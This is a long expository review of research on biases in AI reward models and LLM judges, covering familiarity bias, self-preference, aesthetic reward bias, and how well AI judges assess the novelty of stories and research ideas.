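A developer can also look for an evaluator's mistakes and train it on the corrections. Waiting for users to find the mistakes is slow, so *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. The method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs most influence what it learns.

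For each pair of good and bad responses, REFORM generates a new good response that the reward model underrates. It uses a language model trained to give good responses and, at each step, picks one of that model's most likely next tokens that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. It also generates a bad response that the reward model overrates, using a language model trained on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the reward. It keeps a new good response only if the reward model scores it below the original bad one, and a new bad response only if the reward model scores it above the original good one. Pathmanathan and Huang add these pairs to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the reward model.

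They tested the method on two sets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. To check robustness, they altered the test responses in four ways: padding them, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful phrases, and misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones and did about as well on unaltered responses.

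REFORM works like the comparison that separated depth from polish, since each new pair gives the reward model an example in which two features it had treated as one occur separately. It is well suited to harmful answers because a dangerous instruction is still dangerous when misspelled, so the original label still applies. But the labels depend on the two language models reliably producing good and bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check samples of them, and suggest that having people label the discovered cases could make the labels more reliable.

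A new kind of work may have no existing label to carry over. A language model trained to write good essays of a familiar kind would rarely produce a clumsy but profound one, and if it did, someone would have to decide whether the essay was good before anyone could correct its score.

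## Whether evaluators mistake the familiar for the good

Familiarity bias is an evaluator's tendency to score an output higher because it is typical or easy to predict. This bias would harm a search for new work more than scores that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With those errors, the search would miss some good new outputs but keep others, while an evaluator with a strong familiarity bias would repeatedly pass over good new work.

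### Raters who prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the bias starts with the people who label the training data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to think that text is truer and better if it is easy to process. If raters have these habits, a reward model trained on their choices will learn them too. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an output y to a prompt x as

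r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the output's true quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model assigns to the output. A base model is a language model trained to predict a large amount of text but not trained as an assistant, so its probabilities are a rough measure of how typical a text is. The weight α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when those outputs are compared. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good outputs gets the higher reward.

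To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token under a base model. Their estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

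Suppose a conventional story has a true quality of 1.0 and a stranger one has 1.4. Their average log-probabilities per token are −2 and −3. With α at 0.57 and the noise left out, the rewards are

conventional story: 1.0 + 0.57 × (−2) = −0.14

stranger story: 1.4 + 0.57 × (−3) = −0.31.

These raters choose the better story only 46% of the time, while under the Bradley-Terry formula raters with no bias would choose it 60% of the time. It would have to be better by more than 0.57 to be chosen more than half the time. The gap of 1 between the log-probabilities is large but not extreme, since the published results imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the HelpSteer pairs.

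This bias differs from the missing-data problem behind premise 2, because the error is in the labels. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can keep the bias, and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the bias, because the held-out choices share it.

The bias can also narrow what a generator produces. Suppose several outputs are equally good, and developers train the generator with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. Zhang and colleagues show that the best generator under this reward raises each output's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, so two equally funny jokes that the base model told 80% and 20% of the time would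 appear 94% and 6% of the time. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, though, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text.

The estimates also treat correctness as the only measure of true quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if clearer answers are also more predictable, part of α reflects a sensible preference for clarity. *Verbalized Sampling* includes a wider check, in which five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This check has the same problem, since good answers may be more predictable on average. For stories, it is unclear what a correctness rating would measure.

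### Judges and predictable text

An AI judge could have a bias of its own, on top of any it learned from people. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used *perplexity* to look for such a bias. Perplexity is e to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. The two stories above have perplexities of about 7 and 20. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

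One study first measured the tendency of judges to favour their own answers, using 33,000 chatbot conversations in which a person had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

To find out why judges favour their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Four of six older open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and so did the newer Llama models tested. For most of the older models, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference. This suggests that judges favour their own answers because those answers are easy for them to predict.

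Using people's choices as the baseline partly controls for quality, because a judge counts as biased only if it favours predictable answers more than people do. But the comparison can't detect a bias that judges share with people. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, so they couldn't test this explanation on it.

Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* points out that a judge that got a question wrong may choose its own answer because it is bad at judging answers to such questions, whoever wrote them. After a correction for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

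Most judges have also gone through post-training, the steps that turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training tends to make a model's writing more predictable, and it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

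After training, the models wrote more predictable stories, but their judgments barely changed. Measured by the other family's base model, stories by the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by the OLMo-2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by even one percentage point. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, that preference could have grown by at most about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

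The preferences were also small to begin with. For stories of equal length, a difference of 1 in average log-probability made the OLMo-2 judges 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, and the Zephyr judges 2 to 8 points less likely. Most of these estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, the α of 0.57 for Zhang and colleagues' human raters would turn an even split into 64 to 36, a shift of 14 points. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of text, but it gives no sign that the judges were more biased than the human raters.

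As a check, Nik Khah and Bahreini had the judges compare stories with copies that had the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two base models still chose the real story, but the trained OLMo-2 versions chose it only about 47% of the time, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the Zephyr version took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text was any good. This is the opposite of familiarity bias, so a developer who asks for creativity to correct for that bias could end up rewarding nonsense.

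### Human and AI stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared a judge with readers on finished stories. They took 100 stories that people posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users write fiction from premises that others suggest. They then had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each write 20 stories from other premises on the forum.

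The 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated each dimension in a separate session so that one score couldn't influence the next. Neither the readers nor the judge was told who had written each story. The average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
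| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
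| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups. They rated the AI stories slightly higher on every dimension except surprise, but only the gaps in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including originality, value and creativity, so its scores couldn't be used to pick the most original of the 100.

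The judge's bias was larger on novelty than on overall creativity. On novelty, the judge put the AI stories ahead by 0.70, while the readers put them ahead by 0.15. On overall creativity, the gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. Only the judge's gap was statistically significant, because its scores varied so little. Tutone and colleagues call the pattern self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories. It may favour a style that many AI models share.

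Tutone and colleagues also compared how the judge and the readers ranked the human stories, using Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's ranking was almost unrelated to the readers'. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 correlations.

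With about two readers per story, the readers' averages are noisy, so even an excellent judge's scores would have a correlation with them well below 1. Readers may also agree less about surprise than about how detailed a story is, which would lower the correlation for surprise further. Still, the judge's creativity scores seem to partly reflect detail. They followed its elaboration scores most closely and had no relationship with its surprise scores, while readers' creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality, surprise and value.

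There was also some direct evidence of familiarity bias. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity under the judge model and found that the judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 dimensions. The relationship was strongest for originality and novelty, where one would expect less predictable stories to score higher. Readers also tended to rate predictable text slightly higher. Perplexity under a smaller Llama model correlated at −0.23 with their ratings of effectiveness and −0.21 with their ratings of elaboration.

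The study used only one judge, and a stronger model might do better. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, so some premises may have been better than others. The readers, 91% of whom were native Italian speakers, could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, which may have hidden differences in style that the judge could detect in the English.

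### Reward models trained on readers' votes

Learned evaluators can judge stories better when they are trained on readers' choices. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from the same Reddit forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. They tested the models on 2,480 pairs of later stories.

Upvotes also depend on things other than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the totals in each pair had to differ by at least 25%. The winner had to be the more recent story, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. They also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without this step, a small reward model strongly preferred the longer story.

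The most accurate trained reward models chose the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, and 56% to 66% for small open models without the training. Training a model to explain its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%. The most accurate reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so learning from relevant examples seems to have mattered more than general ability.

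Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, so the votes also don't suggest that readers on this forum dislike surprises. But a story with a surprising plot can be written in predictable sentences, and its perplexity might then be low. Studies that measure familiarity by perplexity may therefore miss much of what readers mean by surprise.

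Fein and colleagues next tested a reward model on new AI stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and online workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers chose the high-scoring story 57% of the time and the low-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Some of what the reward model had learned carried over to AI stories, but 57% is modest for a choice between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories.

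LitBench provides less evidence about unusual stories. The training and test stories came from one forum with its own conventions, and the minimum of 10 upvotes may have excluded some of the strangest. An overall accuracy of 78% could also hide a familiarity bias. Suppose the more predictable story won in 60% of the pairs. A reward model that was right in 90% of those pairs and in 60% of the others would score 78% overall (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs would show whether the model did worse when the less predictable story won.

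### Unpolished photographs and unhappy faces

An image prompt can state that the user wants something unpolished, which gives a clearer standard for the score. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used this in *Position* to test HPSv3, a reward model that scores how attractive an image is and how well it fits a prompt. They started with 2,928 photographs from a photography site, all with features such as deliberate blur, film damage or extreme exposure. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content.

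An image generator then produced a clean picture from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both images against the full caption, which asked for the unpolished look. The clean picture still scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 15. For film damage and similar effects, the gap was 13.2 points.

The clean pictures were AI-generated and the others were photographs, so part of the gap could be a preference for AI images. Another of Guo and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by using only AI-generated images, with a conventional and an unpolished version of each of 300 scenes. A large AI model, whose decisions agreed well with people's, decided which version better fit the prompt for the unpolished one. HPSv3 chose that image only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, which weren't trained on aesthetic preferences,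 chose it 91% and 97% of the time.

In a third test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose it 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. The difference in emotion was clearly visible, so the most likely explanation is that HPSv3 gave pleasantness more weight than the prompt.

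HPSv3 seems to prefer what its raters found attractive, however familiar the alternatives are, so this is not quite familiarity bias. Angry faces and blurry photographs are common, and Munch's *The Scream*, one of the best-known paintings in the world, scored only 5.23, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15. HPSv3's developers also trained it only on pairs on which raters agreed very strongly, which probably removed many of the images that divide opinion. An evaluator with this bias would mark down new work that was ugly or disturbing but might score pretty new work generously.

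### When the unusual text really is worse

A judge that prefers predictable stories may sometimes be right, since a text can be hard to predict simply because it makes no sense. To show familiarity bias, researchers need an unusual text that scores lower than a more familiar one of equal quality.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs and failed. They used the final Zephyr model to write stories for twelve prompts and tried three ways of making them less predictable. Asking the model for an improbable story made the results, if anything, slightly more predictable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories much less predictable but also less coherent. When they rated four of these stories alongside ordinary ones for coherence, without knowing which were which, the high-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and the ordinary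 ones all got 5. In one high-temperature story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries.

Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Of the four less predictable stories they read, one scored 1 for coherence and another scored 2. A third scored 4.5, and they judged it better and more creative than its more predictable partner. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs from the last two methods. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to establish how often unusual stories are worse, but a judge that made the same choices would not have been showing bias.

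The same uncertainty affects *Verbalized Sampling*, which also tested a way to get more varied outputs, in this case by asking a model for several responses along with their probabilities. For stories, this raised a measure of diversity from 22.2 to 34.7, while the average quality score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 59.3 to 56.5. The stories could have been slightly worse, or the judge could have scored them lower because they were less typical. The human raters compared only how different the outputs were, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right.

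Even an evaluator that is right about unusual stories on average can be wrong about the good ones. Suppose that coherent stories deserve a 7 and incoherent ones a 2, and that 40% of unusual stories and 10% of familiar ones are incoherent. Unusual stories then deserve an average of 5.0 and familiar ones 6.5, so a fair evaluator would score the unusual group lower on average. An evaluator that scored every familiar story correctly but gave every unusual story a 5 would get both averages right, yet it would rank every coherent unusual story below every coherent familiar one. A tester could detect this only by having people pick out the coherent unusual stories and checking how the evaluator scored them.

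## How AI judges do on new research ideas

Stories have no agreed standard of quality, but researchers can test AI judges of research against the expert reviews that conferences publish for thousands of papers. The reviewers often assess whether the work was original. A judge of research ideas must assess whether an idea is new, which depends on what other people have already done, and whether it is worth pursuing. There is more evidence on novelty.

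### How much the prompt matters

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, built a test from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They used an AI model to find passages where reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth for its research area. For the less novel group, they reversed every condition. They left out papers that fit neither group, which should have made the test easy.

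Sternlicht and colleagues also paired ideas from papers that reviewers had praised with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they assumed were less novel. They gave the model only the research area and no access to the literature. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who or what had written each idea. The professor chose the human idea every time and rated none of the AI ideas as novel. The strongest AI judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong.

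Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted as judges. Their training data ended before the conference's submission deadline, so they couldn't have learned the reviewers' verdicts. Each judge compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won.

In one version of the prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In another, they asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included an AI idea, switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, with ties counted as wrong. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the judge was unreliable even if some of the labels were wrong.

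On pairs of human papers, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was steadier, which would have been badly wrong for AI ideas.

Mentioning reviewers may have helped so much because, in the pairs with an AI idea, the right answer was always a real conference submission. The mention might have led the judge to pick the idea that seemed more like an accepted paper, which would raise its accuracy without it judging novelty any better. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in one format to remove differences in style, and accuracy still shifted in the same direction. But rewriting wouldn't hide differences in content, such as how realistic a proposal is, so this explanation remains possible.

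Other changes helped some judges and hurt others. When the judges rated one human-written idea at a time, removing the definition of novelty from the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 10.3 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 5.9. Removing a warning against giving credit for trivial advances made every judge worse at comparisons involving AI ideas, but usually had little effect on comparisons between human papers. Perhaps many of the AI ideas were small additions to existing work but sounded more original.

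These shifts matter for research on idea generators because developers often use an AI judge to show that a new generator is better than an old one. In a test of such comparisons, changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. It also changed the stronger generator's win rate by up to 29 percentage points.

### Why looking up earlier work helped so little

More reasoning effort and access to the literature did not reliably help the judges. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered their scores by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. Giving them the abstracts of five related papers significantly helped only some judges, by at most 16 points. Sternlicht and colleagues then tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, with unlimited web searches. It did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Two specialized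 systems for checking novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts had changed the judge's answer from right to wrong. In one, the judge had agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The papers showed that the concepts were old, as the parts of any combinational novelty are, but not that anyone had combined them. In another case, the judge had correctly described an idea as a combination of known components. It changed its answer to novel after reading five abstracts that didn't contain the combination, although absence from five abstracts is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it.

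### Research questions that experts found more obvious

A full research proposal is hard to judge because its value depends on whether its method will work. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) therefore tested judges on research questions alone. They gave language models the main earlier work that each of a set of recent computer science papers had built on, and asked for five questions which that work raised. They compared these with the paper's own question, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed from the paper.

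In 50 cases, two experts and two AI judges rated how non-obvious the questions were. They compared the authors' question with the best of five from GPT-5.5:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

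Gemini's 82% does not show that it prefers AI questions, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single question. A judge that ranked the six questions at random would put one of GPT-5.5's first in five cases out of six, or 83%. The experts' preference for the authors' question is stronger evidence, because they chose it over five attempts by GPT-5.5. However, the experts may have recognized some of the authors' questions, since the benchmark used only the most cited tenth of papers in each subfield.

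The experts said that many of the AI questions looked like gaps in the literature but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Gemini could detect this when asked directly. It rated how closely a question was tied to one source on a scale from 0 to 3, giving GPT-5.5's least narrow question an average of 1.35 and the authors' question 0.47. But it apparently didn't treat narrowness as a reason to call a question obvious. A developer might get better judgements by asking about such weaknesses separately, but only if someone has already identified them.

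Sinhahajari and colleagues measured how similar each question was in meaning to the background papers, and the authors' questions were slightly closer than the AI questions. A simple measure of distance would therefore have given the wrong answer here. The experts evidently meant something else by "narrow". A question can use unfamiliar terms and still ask only for a small adjustment to one paper's method.

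### Scores that stay near the middle

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested whether judges can tell that an idea has no novelty at all, which comparisons don't reveal. They used 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. They kept only papers whose reviewers' scores differed by no more than one point, and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The judges read a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers.

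None of the seven models correctly identified any idea with a score of 1. They mostly gave 3s and 4s. Yet their reasons were much like the reviewers'. In an automated comparison, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new.

GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. Macro-F1 combines two rates for each of the five possible scores, then averages the results. The first rate is the share of ideas deserving a given score that received it, and the second is how often the judge was right when it gave that score. Guessing at random, using each score as often as the reviewers did, would average about 20.

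GPT-5's scores were also off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86. By either measure, GPT-5 did no better than someone who hadn't read the ideas. It may still have tended to score more novel ideas higher, which neither measure would show.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, suspected that the models contained more information than their scores suggested. They let nine open models reason about an idea and stopped them just before they answered. They then used *probing*, which meant training a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the numbers that represented the model's internal state at that point. They inserted the classifier's prediction into the model's text, and the model continued from there.

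Probing improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over the best alternative for each model, and most of the models correctly identified at least some ideas at both ends of the scale. But the macro-F1 scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, and random guessing would get about 20. The classifier was trained on 1,104 scored ideas, which also showed how often reviewers use each score. That information alone could correct the models' tendency to give too few 1s and 5s.

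If the probe had uncovered hidden knowledge of the literature, larger models should have done better, because they tend to remember more. But a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 24.4, while a Llama model with 70 billion scored 20.6. Schopf and colleagues clearly reduced the models' tendency to give middling scores, but there is much less evidence that their method made the models good at recognizing novelty.

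The test may be part of the problem. ICLR asked reviewers to rate "novelty and significance" together, so an idea that was new but minor could get a low score. All the models were also trained on text written after 2022, so they could rate an idea that surprised reviewers that year as ordinary if their training data included papers that built on it.

### A judge that agreed with people

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) got a much better result. They studied AI agents that made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions, such as identifying plant diseases from photographs. Three annotators rated 300 of the attempts from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational), according to how much the approach differed from the agent's earlier attempts. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with theirs. The result depended little on the prompt, as the correlation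 stayed at or above 0.68 when Bhushan and colleagues removed parts of it, such as the examples.

The most important difference is probably what each judge could compare the work with. GPT-5 saw all the agent's earlier attempts, at most ten per run, and judged whether an approach was new to that agent, which is Boden's P-creativity. A conference reviewer has to judge whether an idea is new to everyone, and no prompt can hold the whole literature. At the other extreme, *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a paper's own description of what was new about it, and found that the models had a limited understanding of novelty.

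Schopf and Färber's judges also received related papers, so supplying earlier work can't be the whole explanation. The questions differed too. Bhushan and colleagues' annotators used concrete examples to rate how much a method had changed. Adjusting the learning rate, a training setting, counted as routine, while switching from one model to a carefully tested combination of models counted as exploratory. A simple measure of the distance between attempts correlated at 0.64 with their ratings, so much of their task was noticing that something had changed. A reviewer must also decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, which is partly a judgement of value.

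The measures also test different things. A judge that scored every attempt one point too high could still have a perfect rank correlation, but all its scores would be wrong under Schopf and Färber's macro-F1. The contrast between 0.73 and 17.2 therefore exaggerates the difference in ability, though Sternlicht and colleagues' results show that measurement doesn't explain all of it.

Bhushan and colleagues also asked how new the attempts were compared with everything people had submitted to the competition. They selected the most similar of up to 3,747 public solutions, and GPT-5 then rated each attempt's novelty against those. The annotators hadn't rated this kind of novelty, so we can be less sure that GPT-5 judged it well.

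On this measure, solutions by an agent running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42, almost twice the 0.74 for gold-medal solutions by people, but only 21% of the agent's runs performed well enough to win any medal. Bhushan and colleagues also scored solutions written for a different competition, with a different type of data. These were rated the most novel, averaging 2.39, so a search guided by this score alone would favour solutions to the wrong problem.

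### Expert opinion before and after the experiments

A new and plausible research idea can still fail when someone tries it. In an earlier study, experts rated an AI agent's research ideas higher than those of human researchers, including for novelty. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the AI ideas also led to better research.

They recruited 43 researchers and assigned each an idea at random from topics the researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the results. The average scores, from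 1 to 10, were as follows:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas never lost more than 0.6. The judges who overrated the AI ideas at first were all human experts, so this flaw is not unique to AI judges. An AI judge that had learned to predict the experts' first impressions perfectly would have overrated the same ideas.

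After the experiments, the human ideas averaged higher on all four measures. With only 43 ideas, those differences could easily be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, they saw that some methods barely improved on simpler ones. They also noticed problems that few had raised before, such as missing comparisons and a need for a lot of computing power.

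The researchers had also made six of the AI projects less ambitious by replacing a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of those ideas had impressed reviewers largely because it involved consulting native speakers of many languages. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six projects, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

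The fall in novelty scores is odd, because an experiment can't change what earlier papers contain. Reviewers may have recognized more overlap with earlier work once they saw a method in detail. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of the whole project, including its originality. In that case, their novelty scores partly measured value, and a judge trained on those scores would learn to mix the two.

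The first ratings were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would succeed. For most measures, an idea's scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas that first excited reviewers most tended to score lower than the others after the experiments. Noise in the ratings would weaken a positive correlation but would turn it negative only by chance, which is possible in such a small sample.

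All the ideas were about prompting language models. The AI ideas came from a model that is now old, and a current one might propose ideas that hold up better. The experiments also measured only whether an idea worked within three months, not whether it would later lead to a better one.

### How well human reviewers do

Human reviewers, the standard that AI judges fall short of in these results, often disagree with one another. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had two committees independently review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected three-quarters of the other's choices. The committees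 agreed more often than that, but an AI judge that matched one committee perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) checked reviews by people and by nine open models against what happened to the papers after publication. One measure was disruptiveness, which is high when later researchers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on, as if the paper had replaced that work.

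Both human reviewers and models tended to give disruptive papers lower scores. The correlation was −0.09 for the human reviewers and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest tendency. These correlations are weak, accounting for about 1% and 4% of the variation in scores. Some of the low scores may also have been fair, because a disruptive paper isn't necessarily a good one. Still, this tendency would hinder a search for transformational ideas, and a model trained on reviewers' scores could learn it.

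Akella and colleagues also tested how well AI models and human reviewers could identify hits, the papers that ended up among the 1% most cited in their field. Given one hit and one other paper, gpt-oss-120b would score the hit higher about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the human reviewers, 53% for another model, and 50% for guessing.

The comparison was probably unfair to the human reviewers. The test included hits they had recognized, hits they had missed, and ordinary papers they had overrated. As Akella and colleagues describe it, the test included no group of ordinary papers that the reviewers had rightly scored low, so it left out many of their successes. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because it takes years to find out which papers become hits, and by then a model's training data could well have included the hits and later papers that praised them. The result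 suggests that spotting future hits is hard for both people and models, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could spot them among new ideas.

The models also rarely gave low scores. Their average scores for full papers ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. They were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people rated between 0 and 3, but by about 1 point or less on papers that people rated 7 or higher. More explicit scoring instructions, together with more reasoning, reduced gpt-oss-120b's average error from 1.88 points to 1.13 on a smaller set of papers. If a developer tests a judge this generous mostly on good papers, it can look accurate and then let weak papers through.

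### Finding faults in a paper

AI judges do much better when the task is to find faults. Kim and colleagues collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals and split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important, and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer.

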